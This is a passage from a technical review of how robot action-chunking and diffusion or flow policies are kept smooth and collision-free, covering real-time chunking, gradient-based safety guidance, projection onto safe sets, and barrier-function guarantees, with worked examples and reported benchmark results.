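where the sum runs over the steps k that both chunks cover, and ρ reduces the weight of distant steps. Forward contrast prefers chunks that are close to other samples from the trained policy and far from samples of a weaker, undertrained version.

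In the obstacle example, if the previous chunk passed on the left, the chance that none of 16 new draws passes on the left is about three in a million. Bidirectional Decoding therefore almost always has a chunk that continues the plan. Liu and colleagues report a 32% relative improvement over redrawing without selection on seven simulated tasks. When a real robot had to pick up a moving cup, the method succeeded twice as often as the alternatives.

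### Real-time chunking

Black and colleagues' real-time chunking (RTC) makes the new chunk agree with the old one as the policy generates the new chunk. They adapted the method from image inpainting, in which a model fills in a missing part of a picture to match the rest. The robot keeps following the old chunk until the new one is ready, so RTC fixes the new chunk's first few actions to the old plan and fills in the remainder.

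Let x be the partly denoised chunk at time t, v the velocity predicted by the network, and Y the unexecuted part of the old chunk. At each sampling step, RTC estimates the finished chunk, x̂ = x + (1 − t)v, and corrects the velocity:

v′ = v + min(β, (1 − t)/(t r²)) · Jᵀ W (Y − x̂)

where r² = (1 − t)²/(t² + (1 − t)²). The difference Y − x̂ measures the disagreement with the old plan. J is the derivative of x̂ with respect to x, and it converts this disagreement into a change to the noisy chunk. The limit β, set to 5, keeps the correction stable when sampling takes few steps.

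W is a diagonal matrix of weights, one for each action in the chunk. With π0.5, a chunk has 50 actions, and the robot normally executes 25 before switching to a new chunk. If computing a new chunk takes six control steps, the first six actions get weight 1, the next 19 get weights that fall towards 0, and the last 25 get weight 0. Black and colleagues found that weighting only the first six is often not enough to stop the new chunk from changing strategy.

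In the obstacle example, with a perfect network, five steps and initial noise of 1, ordinary sampling moves the point through 0.78, 0.63, 0.61 and 0.79 to 1.00, which passes on the right. If the old chunk passed on the left and has weight 1, RTC moves the point through 0.78, 0.29, −0.31 and −0.65 to −1.00, which also passes on the left. The first step is the same in both cases because x̂ does not yet depend on the noise, which makes J zero.

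RTC can preserve an unsafe plan in the same way. If the old chunk was heading for the shelf at +3, the same calculation ends at 3.00, whereas a fresh draw would avoid the shelf 99% of the time. Bidirectional Decoding is less likely to preserve a rare mode, because there is only a 15% chance that at least one of 16 draws goes to the shelf.

Black and colleagues tested RTC on 12 simulated tasks that involve throwing, catching and balancing, with 2,048 runs per setting. RTC handled delay better than the other methods tested, and its advantage over Bidirectional Decoding grew with the delay. Bidirectional Decoding also needed much more computation because it sampled 64 chunks per decision in these tests.

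On six real-world two-armed tasks with π0.5, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable, RTC completed more of the task per unit of time than the other methods at every delay. The difference was statistically significant with 100 or 200 milliseconds of added delay. Extra delay did not slow RTC, but it steadily slowed a robot that paused between chunks. The team did not try Bidirectional Decoding on the robots because it took 223 milliseconds to compute each chunk, compared with 97 for RTC and 76 for ordinary sampling.

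### What later methods change

RTC's corrections take time to compute, which lengthens the delay they address. *Training-Time Action Conditioning for Efficient Real-Time Chunking* (Black, Ren and colleagues, 2025) removes this extra computation by training the network to continue from actions the robot has already committed to. In training, the network receives the first few actions of a demonstrated chunk without noise and learns to generate the rest. This version did better than the original in simulation at delays of two or more steps, and about equally well at making espresso and building boxes on real robots. But it conditions only on the committed actions, so it cannot use the later part of the old plan as a softer guide.

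*Learning Native Continuation for Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that a robot using RTC could still switch modes from one chunk to the next. While stacking bowls, it alternated between bowls and between its left and right arms. The paper's method, Legato, trains the policy to start from a mixture of known actions and noise, with a smaller share of known actions at later steps. On five real tasks, Legato finished 15% to 23% sooner than RTC, and its consecutive chunks agreed more closely.

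Results on long delays conflict. In *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) saw RTC's performance fall markedly when they added delay on a real Franka arm. RTC itself added 55 to 64 milliseconds in their system, compared with 21 in the original study, and their robot ran at 15 commands per second instead of 50. They also point out that, even when chunks join smoothly, the first actions the robot executes after an observation come from the old chunk and may not suit the new scene. Their method trains the policy to produce good later actions despite this mismatch. At the longest delay in the simulated tasks, plain switching succeeded 45% of the time, their method 78%, and their method combined with RTC 79%.

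Staying consistent can also make a policy lose some of its alternatives, which raises the same safety concern as mode collapse. *Reactive Real-Time Flow Policies via Asynchronous Distribution Alignment* (2026) finds that RTC can produce a narrower range of actions than the original VLA when the demonstrators' choices depended on earlier events. It proposes training the faster policy to reproduce the original's wider range.

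Reaction time limits every method that commits to actions in advance. *FASTER* (2026) argues that work on real-time VLAs has concentrated on smoothness and often overlooked reaction time. π0.5 has a six-step delay, so a new observation cannot affect the robot for 120 milliseconds. An arm moving at one metre per second travels 12 centimetres in that time, or about 32 centimetres if another 200 milliseconds of delay is added.

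## Steering the sampler away from unsafe actions with gradients

Real-time chunking corrects a new chunk of actions during sampling to keep it close to the old plan. Safety guidance also makes corrections during sampling, but uses them to push the sample away from unsafe actions, without changing the trained network.

### Deriving the push

Let L(a) be the cost of action a, such as how deeply the robot would penetrate an obstacle. The aim is to sample each action in proportion to its probability under the policy, π(a), times a safety weight that shrinks as the cost grows:

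p*(a) ∝ π(a) · exp(−βL(a))

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If hitting the shelf has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, β = 5 lowers the shelf's probability from 1% to about 0.007%. For any finite cost, the weight never reaches zero, so some risk remains.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

∇ log p*(a) = ∇ log π(a) − β∇L(a)

Guidance therefore adds the gradient of the log weight to the score. This equation holds for finished actions, but the sampler works with a noisy point x that could still become many different actions. Under the new distribution, the probability of x is its old probability times the average safety weight of those actions. The exact correction to the score is therefore

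∇ₓ log E[exp(−βL(a)) | x]

In a flow policy, adding g to the score means adding g · (1 − t)/t to the velocity. The exact correction replaces the average â in the velocity formula with one that also weights each demonstrated action by its safety. If a box blocks the left side, and both the box and the shelf have a very high cost, only +1 keeps any weight. The average is then +1 from the first step, so every noise vector leads to +1.

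### Why the cost needs an estimate of the finished action

The sampler cannot easily compute that expectation. *Constrained Diffusion with Trust Sampling* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) points out that approximating it would take many denoising iterations at every step. Evaluating the cost at x instead is unreliable early in sampling, because x is then mostly noise and a poor predictor of where the robot will go.

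Most methods therefore evaluate the cost on an estimate of the finished action. For a flow policy, *OmniGuide* (Song, Le and colleagues, 2026) uses the same estimate as real-time chunking, â = x + (1 − t)v, which is where x would land if it kept its current velocity v until t = 1. With a perfect network, this estimate equals the average of all the finished actions that x could still become. The sampler then follows −∇ₓL(â), computed by differentiating through the network.

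The cost function must also be smooth. Bhattacharya and colleagues note that a hard constraint, such as not touching a glass, is either met or violated, so it has no gradient to follow. Guidance instead needs a penalty that grows as the arm approaches the glass, which discourages contact but does not rule it out.

### How the averaged estimate fails

Suppose the cost in the obstacle example is the depth of penetration, which is 0.5 − |a| inside the obstacle and zero outside. None of the demonstrations touches the obstacle, so their average cost and the exact correction are both zero. But the estimate starts at −0.08, where the cost is 0.42, so guidance pushes the sample to the left to avoid a collision that the policy would not have caused.

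With ten steps and a constant weight of 1 on the push, initial noise of 0.2 leads to −1 instead of +1. The boundary between the two sides moves from 0.13 to about 0.30, so the share of samples that pass on the left rises from 55% to about 62%. That is harmless here, but in other cases the same shift could favour a side that is worse in a way the cost function leaves out.

If the demonstrations were split equally and never hit the shelf, the estimate would start at 0, the middle of the obstacle. A smooth collision cost peaks there, so its gradient is zero.

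With more coordinates, the gradient can point towards neither mode. Suppose the obstacle is a low bar whose top is only 0.1 above the height at which all the demonstrations pass. The shortest way out of the bar is over the top, so the gradient at the average points upwards, where no demonstration went. Differentiating through a perfect network removes nearly all of this upward component, because the demonstrations hardly vary in height, but the sampler is then left with no useful correction.

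Bhattacharya and colleagues give a real arm as an example. They found two sets of joint angles that put the hand within 0.02 mm of the same point. The average of the two sets puts it 31 cm away. They also derive an approximation for the error in the cost:

E[L(a) | x] − L(â) ≈ ½ ⟨∇²L(â), Cov(a | x)⟩

The right-hand side multiplies the curvature of the cost by the spread of the actions that x could still become. The spread is greatest early in sampling, before x has settled into a mode. Sharpening the cost to resemble the true constraint increases its curvature, so a more faithful cost can make guidance less reliable. Changing β does not help, because the gradient is evaluated at the wrong point.

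Some samplers avoid gradients by drawing several partly denoised candidates and keeping the best, but they have the same problem if they score the candidates with the averaged estimate. *MOSAIC* (2026) warns that the sampler may discard a promising candidate with a low early score before evaluating its final behaviour. It therefore scores candidates only after complete denoising and searches separately within each mode.

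When x can only become one kind of action, the estimate is accurate and guidance can work very well. In *BayesFP* (2026), a diffusion policy collided in 100% of runs after the experimenters added a cylinder to the simulated task Can. Four guided samplers that were given the cylinder's exact position and size cut the collision rate to 0–4% and raised task success from 58% to 72–84%. This fits what Mazza and colleagues found, that standard benchmarks have barely more than one mode per state on average.

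### Weak and strong penalties

Even after the policy has committed to a mode, the gradient can point the wrong way. Suppose the box fills the left side from −1.5 to −0.5, next to the original obstacle, so that everything from −1.5 to 0.5 is blocked. For a sample heading to −1, the nearest free position is −1.5. A weak push doesn't overcome the policy's velocity, so the robot hits the box. A strong push sends the robot to the left of −1.5, where nobody has driven. Neither push gets the robot to +1, the safe position the demonstrators used.

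Bhattacharya and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off. In a two-dimensional navigation task, the unguided policy collided in 35.3% of samples. Guidance with a step size of 0.1 lowered this only to 31.3%, while a step size of 3 eliminated collisions. But the robot was also supposed to travel at a preferred height, and no step size satisfied both requirements. In another task, an arm had to reach a point with its gripper facing down. Increasing the step size tenfold raised full success from 2.2% to 6.7%, but the share of runs that reached the point at all, which was 98.9% without guidance, fell from 70.0% to 7.8%.

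The best step size also depends on the scene. In a test on six navigation scenes, the step size was tuned separately for each one. Guidance succeeded in 100% of runs in a scene with one dominant safe corridor, but in 7% where the only safe route was a narrow passage that the policy rarely used. 41% of guided runs stayed entirely within the area covered by the demonstrations, compared with 80% of unguided runs.

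*CAPE* (2025) concludes that guidance only works if the demonstrations contain enough different routes for the sampler to move towards a safer one. Similarly, *DetAug* (2026) argues that steering a frozen policy can only reweight, deflect or choose among the policy's existing modes. Guidance therefore cannot restore a mode lost through mode collapse.

### A safety field learned from the demonstrations

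Guidance usually requires someone to specify where the obstacles are. Ding, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safe Imitation Learning via Potential Field-Guided Flow Matching*, infer this from the demonstrations, on the assumption that places the experts avoided are often unsafe. Their method estimates the density p̂ of demonstrated positions by placing a small smooth bump on each one and adding the bumps together. It then defines a potential

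φ(a) = log p̂(a) − c · d(a, H)

where H is the region in which the density exceeds a threshold, d is the distance to it, and c is a positive constant. At each sampling step, the method adds the gradient of φ, times a weight λ, to the flow velocity. It evaluates this gradient at the noisy point itself, so it never averages left and right, but early in sampling that point is not a meaningful action.

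The table gives collision rates in percent. A simulated arm had to reach past a wall in one robot task and push a block past a wall in another. In the handwriting task, an arm drew letters while avoiding forbidden areas.

| Simulated task | Flow | Flow with field | Diffusion | Diffusion with field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 0.33 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Large maze | 9.2 | 3.2 | 8.8 | 7.6 |
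| Reach | 34.0 | 18.0 | 35.0 | 33.0 |
| Push | 30.0 | 25.0 | 33.3 | 30.3 |
| Handwriting | 25.33 | 0.67 | not tested | not tested |

Success rates in the maze, reaching and pushing tasks barely changed. A real arm using the flow policy to draw the letter S entered the forbidden area in 4 of 10 runs without the field and in none of 10 with it. If the field had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 9% of the time.

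In the large maze, weights below 0.1 had almost no effect, weights from 0.4 to 0.8 worked well, and higher weights sharply increased collisions. Ding and colleagues suspect that the stronger push makes the robot overshoot the demonstrated path and hit the obstacle on the opposite side.

The field reflects only the conditions during the demonstrations, so it cannot protect against a new box. In the obstacle example, the density is highest at −1, so the field would keep attracting the robot to that side after the box arrived. It could help with the shelf only if the density threshold were high enough to leave the 1% of trips to +3 outside H. Ding and colleagues tested only stationary obstacles and offer no guarantee against collisions.

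### Taking several gradient steps and knowing when to stop

Ordinary guidance takes one gradient step on the cost at each denoising step. Trust Sampling, the method of Huang and colleagues, can take several, with two rules for stopping:

1. A schedule limits the optimisation according to the variance at the current noise level, because the cost of the estimate is a poor guide when the finished action is still very uncertain.
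2. The sampler stops early if the network predicts more noise in the sample than there should be at that level. This suggests that the gradient has pushed the sample away from anything the network saw in training.

The method needs a differentiable cost function but no further training. Huang and colleagues tested it on images and on generated human motion, including obstacle avoidance, and report that it satisfied constraints better and produced more realistic samples than earlier methods.

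Bhattacharya and colleagues later applied it to a simulated arm that had to take a cube from a shelf without touching newly added obstacles. With a step size of 0.1, the arm succeeded without a collision in 28.0% of runs when limited to two gradient steps per denoising step, 53.3% when limited to five and 51.3% when limited to ten. With a step size of 0.005, it succeeded in at most 6.0% of runs under any of these limits. The version limited to five gradient steps made 1,104 network calls per run, compared with 240 without guidance.

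The stopping rules limit how far the sampler follows a misleading gradient, but they do not correct the gradient's direction. In the obstacle example with an equal split, the gradient at the middle is zero, so five steps along it change nothing. The method does not guarantee that the finished action satisfies the constraint.

### Guiding a vision-language-action model in three dimensions

OmniGuide applies guidance to large pretrained robot policies. At each denoising step, it estimates the finished action chunk, uses a model of the robot to calculate the paths of selected points on its body, and compares those paths with a map of obstacles built from camera images. A point within a set distance of an obstacle receives a penalty of −log s, where s is its distance from the nearest surface. The gradient of this penalty pushes the point away with strength 1/s, so the push is ten times as strong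 at 1 cm as at 10 cm. OmniGuide limits the gradient to keep the push from growing without bound.

The method can also select the initial noise. It draws several noise vectors, roughly denoises each one and starts from the one with the lowest cost. In an ablation, Song and colleagues report that this step alone reduced collisions by 18%, gradient guidance alone by 34%, and both together by 46%. Their main result is that the share of runs without a collision rose from 7.0% to 81.0%.

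Guidance protects only the points that it checks. Song and colleagues varied these in a task where GR00T N1.6 turned a kitchen tap:

| Points checked | Task success | Runs without a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 8% |
| Gripper | 84% | 14% |
| Gripper and top of the arm | 72% | 48% |
| Three points | 66% | 58% |
| Five points | 66% | 62% |

With five points, the robot still touched the furniture in 38% of runs. Task success is a poor measure of safety here, because a run with a collision could still count as a success. Errors in measured depth had a similar effect to checking more points. The largest errors tested raised the share of collision-free runs from 48% to 74%, because they made obstacles appear bigger, but lowered task success from 72% to 48%.

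The averaged estimate is a particular concern because Song and colleagues define the cost only for points outside obstacles. They argue that estimates inside obstacles are rare because cameras detect surfaces rather than solid objects. But in a map that contains only surfaces, the inside of an obstacle counts as free space. An estimate at −0.08 would be closest to the left surface at −0.5, so pushing it away from that surface would move it towards the middle of the obstacle.

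Song and colleagues acknowledge that their method provides no strict guarantee and that the cost can have local minima, where the pushes from different obstacles cancel. They built a cluttered scene to produce such a minimum and found that the policy's own movements could carry the robot out of it. The extra computation cut the control rate of their real robot from 30 to about 15 commands per second, although the robot could still react to a person blocking its path.

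### Learning how bad the outcome could be

A sampler can also use a second network that predicts the outcome directly from the noisy plan, without first estimating the finished action. *RS-Diffuser* (Gong, 2026) trains such a network on recorded plans with added noise, each paired with the total reward that followed it. The network predicts quantiles of the reward, and the method averages the lowest ones to calculate CVaR. At each denoising step, the sampler follows the gradient that raises this average.

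Such a network averages outcomes rather than actions. If the left and right routes around an obstacle both earned high rewards, it should predict a high reward for a noisy plan that could become either, even though the average of the two routes is a collision. But the developer needs recorded data with rewards that penalise the danger, so a network trained before the box arrived would have no information about it.

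Gong tested the method in simulations with a hazardous region between the robot and its goal. A four-legged robot using the method spent an average of 269.0 time steps per run in the region, compared with 291.5 for the best competing algorithm, and the results varied by about 20 steps between training runs. In an easier task with a moving point, the point never entered the region with Gong's method or with two of the competing algorithms. Gong did not test the same planner without guidance, so the results do not show how much the CVaR gradient contributed.

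The operator can choose the level of caution after training. On a simulated running task, guiding by the worst 5% of outcomes instead of the worst 20% raised the average reward in the worst tenth of runs from 271 to 305, but lowered the overall average from 452 to 408. Gong gives no guarantee that a plan will avoid the hazard.

### A guarantee with a finite number of samples

Liang and Yu do prove a guarantee, for a sampler that selects among random candidates instead of following a gradient. Their target has the same form as before, π(a) exp(−βC(a)), but C is a risk-adjusted cost that combines the ordinary cost with the terms in the CVaR formula. In the obstacle example, if the shelf has a cost of 1 and β = 1, the ordinary cost lowers the shelf's probability from 1% to 0.37%. Using only the CVaR over the worst 5% effectively multiplies the cost by 20, which lowers the probability to about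 2 in 100 billion.

To reach the target, the method fits a function that predicts the average safety weight from a noisy point, an expectation that gradient guidance only approximates. The training data come from generating many samples with the original model and pairing each noisy point with the finished sample it became. At each denoising step, the method draws several possible next points and favours those with a high predicted weight. This requires fresh randomness at every step, which the usual flow sampler does not have.

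The theorem bounds the total variation distance between the sampler's output and the target, which is the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event. For costs between 0 and 1 and a target based only on the CVaR over the worst fraction α, the bound is

distance ≤ (β/2) · exp(β/α) · √T · ε_v + β · ε_η / (4α)

where T is the number of denoising steps, ε_v is the error in the learned values, and ε_η is the error in the cutoff cost at which the worst outcomes begin. With enough training samples, both errors become as small as desired with high probability. The proof makes several assumptions:

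- The cost has known upper and lower limits.
- The function that the method minimises to find the cutoff is strongly convex, which the method can ensure by adding a quadratic penalty.
- A linear combination of a fixed set of features can represent the true average safety weight exactly, and training comes close to the best fit.
- At every step, the sampler draws exactly from the reweighted distribution, as if it had unlimited candidates.

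Because of the exponential factor, the bound requires a very small value error when dangers are rare. With β = 1, α = 0.05 and ten denoising steps, keeping the first term below 0.01 requires a value error of about 10⁻¹¹, and the number of training samples needed grows at least as fast as the inverse square of that error. With α = 0.2, an error of about 0.00004 is enough. Even then, a distance of 0.01 allows the true probability of an unsafe action to be one percentage point above the target's, which is as large as the original risk of hitting the shelf.

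Liang and Yu's experiments used neural networks instead of the theorem's linear functions, and involved artificial data and images, not robots. On two-dimensional data with occasional extreme values, the worst 20% of samples had an average cost of 8.38 with the original model, 1.34 with selection by ordinary cost and 1.02 with selection by CVaR. About 19% of the original model's samples exceeded a high-cost threshold, compared with 1.95% with selection by ordinary cost and none in this test with selection by CVaR.

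## Projection onto a safe set, and proofs of constraint satisfaction

Gradient guidance makes unsafe actions less likely but cannot rule them out. Projection replaces an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. If the safe set is correct and the projection returns a point in it, the new action is guaranteed to satisfy the constraint.

### How to project an action

The Euclidean projection of an action z onto a safe set C is the point of C at the smallest straight-line distance from z:

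Π(z) = argmin over x in C of ‖x − z‖²

An action that is already safe stays the same. The simplest safe set is a half-space, which contains every action on one side of a flat boundary, {x : a·x ≥ d}. The shortest way to the boundary runs perpendicular to it, in the direction of a. Substituting z + λa into a·x = d gives λ = (d − a·z)/‖a‖², so the projection of an unsafe action is

Π(z) = z + a (d − a·z)/‖a‖²

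If safe actions satisfy 3x₁ + 4x₂ ≥ 10 and the policy returns (1, 1), the left side is 7, so the action is unsafe. Projection adds λ(3, 4) to the action, with λ = 3/25 = 0.12, which gives (1.36, 1.48), a distance of 0.6 from the original.

A developer can project the finished action once, or the partly denoised action after every sampling step. *Constrained Diffusers for Safe Planning and Control* (Zhang, Papachristodoulou and colleagues, 2025) tests the second approach on pretrained diffusion planners. Each step makes the usual denoising update, then applies Π to the result. In a test with a two-dimensional Gaussian and a forbidden disc, most of the projected samples gathered at the edge of the disc. A robot plan on such a boundary satisfies the constraint but leaves no margin for error.

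### Why projection cannot reach a distant safe mode

When a box and the original obstacle together block everything from −1.5 to 0.5, projection moves a sample at −1 to −1.5, the nearest free position. It does not favour the safe mode at +1, which is 2 away, because the formula contains distances but not the policy's probabilities. All 55% of samples that pass on the left end up at −1.5. A blocked sample would move right only if it started to the right of −0.5, and it would stop at 0.5, touching the obstacle.

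Projecting at every step helps some of these samples, because early in sampling they have not yet settled into a mode. With a perfect flow network and ten steps, initial noise of 0 normally leads to −1, but if each step ends with a projection, the first projection moves the point to 0.5. Later projections hold it there until the network's prediction shifts towards the right-hand mode, and it finishes at +1. If the initial noise is −1, the first projection moves the point to −1.5, and it stays there. About 29% of samples end at −1.5, about 70% reach +1, and 1% still hit the shelf, which this constraint does not cover. The result depends on which side of −0.5 the point falls when it is still almost pure noise.

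If a designer defined the safe set as the positions within 0.1 of +1, projection would move −1 to 0.9. The designer would have to know the good route in advance to define this set, and could then simply program that route.

### Barrier functions and the smallest correction

A barrier function b is non-negative exactly on the safe set. For the original obstacle, without the box or the shelf, b(x) = x² − 0.25 works. Barrier methods correct a point's velocity u instead of its position, by requiring

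∇b(x)·u ≥ −κ b(x)

where κ is a positive constant. The left-hand side is the rate at which b changes. Well inside the safe set, b may fall, but it must fall more slowly as the point approaches the boundary. On the boundary b cannot fall at all, so a safe point stays safe. In the unsafe region b is negative, and the inequality forces it to rise.

Many velocities satisfy this condition, and a quadratic program picks the one closest to the velocity v that the policy wanted:

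minimise ‖u − v‖² subject to ∇b(x)·u ≥ −κ b(x)

The condition is linear in u, so the allowed velocities form a half-space and the solution is the projection of v onto it. With κ = 1, a point at x = 1 moving left at a speed of 2 has to slow down to 0.375. At x = 0.5 it must not move left, and at x = 0.3, inside the obstacle, it has to move right at a speed of at least 0.27. At x = 0 the gradient is zero and the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0.25, which no velocity satisfies. Proofs that use barrier functions assume that the program has a solution, and this assumption can fail halfway between two modes.

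Barriers do not solve the problem of the distant mode either. With the box in place, a point in the free space to the left of −1.5 would have to pass through the blocked interval to reach +1. The barrier condition forbids this, even when the point is only a partly denoised sample and not a robot's physical position.

### A safe plan and a safe robot

Papers use "safety guarantee" for two different results. The first is that once sampling has turned noise into a plan, that plan lies in the safe set. The second is that the physical robot does not collide with anything while carrying out the plan. The second result also depends on how accurately the robot follows the plan, what it does between waypoints, and whether the obstacles are where the software represents them.

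Zhang and colleagues measured both. Their planner generates future states, and a second network, the inverse dynamics model, predicts the action that takes the robot from one state to the next. To protect the robot in its own time, they require consecutive planned states to satisfy b(next state) ≥ (1 − κ) b(current state), with κ between 0 and 1. They tested this on two simulated robots with a speed limit on one joint. The table gives the total size of the violations, averaged over ten random environments:

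| Method | Hopper, plan | Hopper, execution | Swimmer, plan | Swimmer, execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 2.55 | 2.61 | 8.38 | 1.12 |
| Projection at every step | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.61 |
| Primal-dual | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

The primal-dual method uses a penalty that grows while the samples violate the constraint, and the augmented Lagrangian method adds a squared penalty. Projection produced perfect plans for both robots, but both still broke the limit when executing them. On Swimmer, the two penalty methods produced slightly worse plans but much safer execution. In another task, a ball had to avoid a moving obstacle whose future path was unknown. Projection lowered the violation rate only from 37.7% to 25.8%, compared with 1.6% for the augmented Lagrangian method.

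The penalty methods have a weaker theoretical target, because their basic form constrains only the average of a violation score g over all samples. If g is −1 for a safe action and +1 for an unsafe one, an average of zero allows half the actions to be unsafe. Zhang and colleagues suggest counting only the positive part of g, so that safe samples cannot cancel out unsafe ones. They also assume that an inverse dynamics model exists and that the robot's inputs have no limits, although real motors have limits.

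### Barriers during sampling

*SafeDiffuser* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) applies barriers in sampling time. Its planner generates a path as a list of waypoints that begin as random noise, so many begin inside obstacles. After each denoising step, a quadratic program makes the smallest change to the waypoints' motion that satisfies the barrier condition.

By the main theorem, if the condition holds for every waypoint at every step, then all waypoints are in the safe set from some step onwards, "with almost probability 1". The theorem requires a known, continuously differentiable constraint and a solution to every quadratic program. For a waypoint that begins inside an obstacle, the proof shows that the violation shrinks at least exponentially, so it gets close to zero but may not reach it in finite time. For example, if the exponent reaches 10, an initial violation of 1 may still be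 about 0.00005.

In a maze, the lowest barrier value on a simple constraint improved from −0.98 to about −0.0000002. Xiao and colleagues attribute the remaining violation to numerical error or to the gaps between sampling steps. The planner's average score fell from 1.02 to about 0.8, with large variation between runs, and each denoising step took 106 milliseconds instead of 7. On an arm with joint limits, the average reward rose from 0.65 to 0.93, perhaps because the limits prevented collisions.

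The barrier can also leave a waypoint stuck on the wrong side of an obstacle while its neighbours move to the other, which Xiao and colleagues call a local trap. Two of their three variants address this by allowing violations early in sampling and tightening the constraint later.

Yang, Jang and Han (2025), in *SafeFlowMatcher*, define a trap as a jump between consecutive waypoints that exceeds a set length. Such a jump can be dangerous as well as inconvenient, since both waypoints may be safe while the straight line between them crosses the obstacle. Their remedy has two phases:

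1. The flow policy generates a complete path without any safety correction, usually in a single step.
2. Starting from that path, the sampler follows a weakened version of the learned velocity, and a quadratic program corrects each waypoint.

The waypoints are then already near their final positions when the barrier starts to act, so fewer of them get stuck. The barrier condition is also different:

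∇b(x)·u ≥ −ε · sgn(b(x) − δ) · |b(x) − δ|^ρ

Here δ is a safety margin, ε is positive, and ρ lies between 0 and 1. Because ρ is less than 1, the required speed falls slowly enough near the boundary for a waypoint to arrive in a finite time, which is at most (δ − b)^(1−ρ) / (ε(1 − ρ)). With ρ = 0.5, ε = 2 and a shortfall of 0.25, this bound is half the sampling time. The theorem guarantees that every waypoint ends in the safe set if the developer chooses ε and ρ to make this time short enough. The actual method also relaxes the condition at the start, which adds to the time.

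In 100 maze trials with two forbidden circles, the corrected paths kept the full margin and had no traps, while the three SafeDiffuser variants had traps in 69% to 100% of trials. Their average score was the same as without constraints. With four correction steps, computing a whole path took 23 milliseconds. Yang and colleagues use no model of the robot's dynamics, so their theorem covers the waypoints but not the robot's motion between them.

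### Plans that the robot can follow

A path can avoid every obstacle and still require a movement that the robot cannot make. Huang, Lederer and colleagues (2025), in *SAD-Flower*, therefore constrain a plan in three ways. Its states must be safe, its actions must respect limits such as maximum torque, and each state must follow from the previous state and action under the robot's dynamics f. Barriers handle the first two. For the third, the method measures the total mismatch

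V = ½ Σ ‖s_k − f(s_{k−1}, a_{k−1})‖²

and requires it to shrink at a rate of at least φ(t)V, where φ(t) = c/(1 − t)² and c is a positive constant. If this holds from time T₀ onwards, V at time t is at most its value at T₀ times exp(c/(1 − T₀) − c/(1 − t)), which goes to zero as t approaches 1. The same schedule brings the barriers to non-negative values. Before T₀ the flow runs without correction, to preserve the variety of its samples.

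The guarantee holds only if the safe and allowed sets are known and a single quadratic program can satisfy all the conditions at once. It also requires f, which can come from a simulator or a model trained on data. With a learned model, the planned states and actions still satisfy their constraints, but the real robot may not reach those states. Huang and colleagues report that their method satisfied all constraints across their benchmarks, and they also applied it to grasping with a robot hand.

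A planner can also project controls instead of states. *Model-Based Diffusion Optimal Control for Multi-Robot Motion Planning* (He, Shaoul and Li, 2026) samples control sequences and computes the resulting states from a known dynamics model, so every planned movement is consistent with that model. Before each simulated step, the method projects the control onto a half-space that approximates the barrier condition. It needs no demonstrations and handles up to 40 robots on larger maps.

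A solver may also fail to find a safe plan when it starts from a poor one. In *D-SafeMPC*, Sayar, Daş and colleagues (2026) address this by running model predictive control, which optimises a plan under a dynamics model, at every denoising step instead of only at the end. They tested the method with moving obstacles in simulation and on a physical Franka arm.

### Constricting barriers

Forcing random noise into a small safe set at the start of sampling requires a large correction. *Provably Safe Generative Sampling with Constricting Barrier Functions* (Gadginmath, Allibhoy and Pasqualetti, 2026) instead starts with an enlarged safe set that contains the noise and shrinks it to the true one during sampling. It adds a relaxation e to the barrier function b, so each step must satisfy b(x) + e ≥ 0. If the initial noise has b = −2, for example, e can start at 2.1 and fall steadily to zero.

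Write B for b(x) + e. The theorem requires each correction to satisfy

B(next step) ≥ (1 − κΔt) · B(current step)

with step size Δt and κΔt no greater than 1. Since B starts non-negative and each step multiplies its lower limit by a non-negative number, B is still non-negative at the end. By then e is zero, so the finished sample is safe. The proof works for safe sets of any shape and for any random noise, because the computer draws the noise before it chooses the correction.

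In practice, the method solves an approximation of this condition that treats the barrier as linear over each step. Suppose that b(x) = 1 − x² and a step moves the sample from 0.9 to 1.005. The linear approximation predicts b = 0.001, but the true value is −0.010, so the sample has left the safe set. Gadginmath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no bound on the accumulated error, although they observed no violations in the finished samples of their experiments. Like other barrier methods, theirs needs a nonzero gradient wherever a correction is necessary.

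According to a second theorem, the distribution of corrected samples stays close to the original, within a bound that depends on the size of the corrections relative to the sampling noise. This would favour early corrections, when the noise is large. But the proof treats the correction as independent of the current noise, although the method computes the correction after drawing that noise. If a single step moves every unsafe draw exactly onto a boundary point, the probability of that point rises from zero to a positive value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which the theorem uses to measure the difference, is then infinite, while the stated bound is finite. The safety proof does not depend on this result. The bound does not apply to flow policies that add no noise during sampling.

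On Push-T, Gadginmath and colleagues limited how sharply an action chunk could bend. An unmodified diffusion policy exceeded the limit 14 times per run on average, and the corrected policy never did so in 100 runs. The average reward stayed at 0.92, and sampling time rose from 47 to 63 milliseconds. This test needed no dynamics model because the constraint applied only to the commanded actions, but collision avoidance would need one.

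### Correcting the action after sampling

A filter can also leave the sampler alone and check the commands it produces. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, add such a filter, called AEGIS, to a VLA:

1. A vision-language model reads the instruction and an image, and names the single obstacle most likely to be in the way.
2. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras turn that region into a cloud of 3D points.
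3. The software fits the smallest ellipsoid that encloses the points, and uses another ellipsoid for the robot's gripper.
4. A quadratic program makes the smallest change to the commanded velocity that satisfies a barrier condition on the distance between the two ellipsoids.

The theorem guarantees that the physical gripper will not hit the obstacle, provided that the gripper starts in a safe position, the obstacle is correctly identified, and the ellipsoids completely enclose the real objects. The last condition is hard to satisfy because the software removes errors by discarding the 20% of points farthest from the centre, and some of those points could belong to a handle or a spout. The theorem does not cover the robot's elbow or a second obstacle.

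Hu and colleagues built the SafeLIBERO benchmark by adding everyday objects near the targets or in the robot's path in 16 LIBERO tasks. The benchmark has 32 scenarios with 50 runs each. They report that AEGIS improved obstacle avoidance by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

### Stopping on the path instead of leaving it

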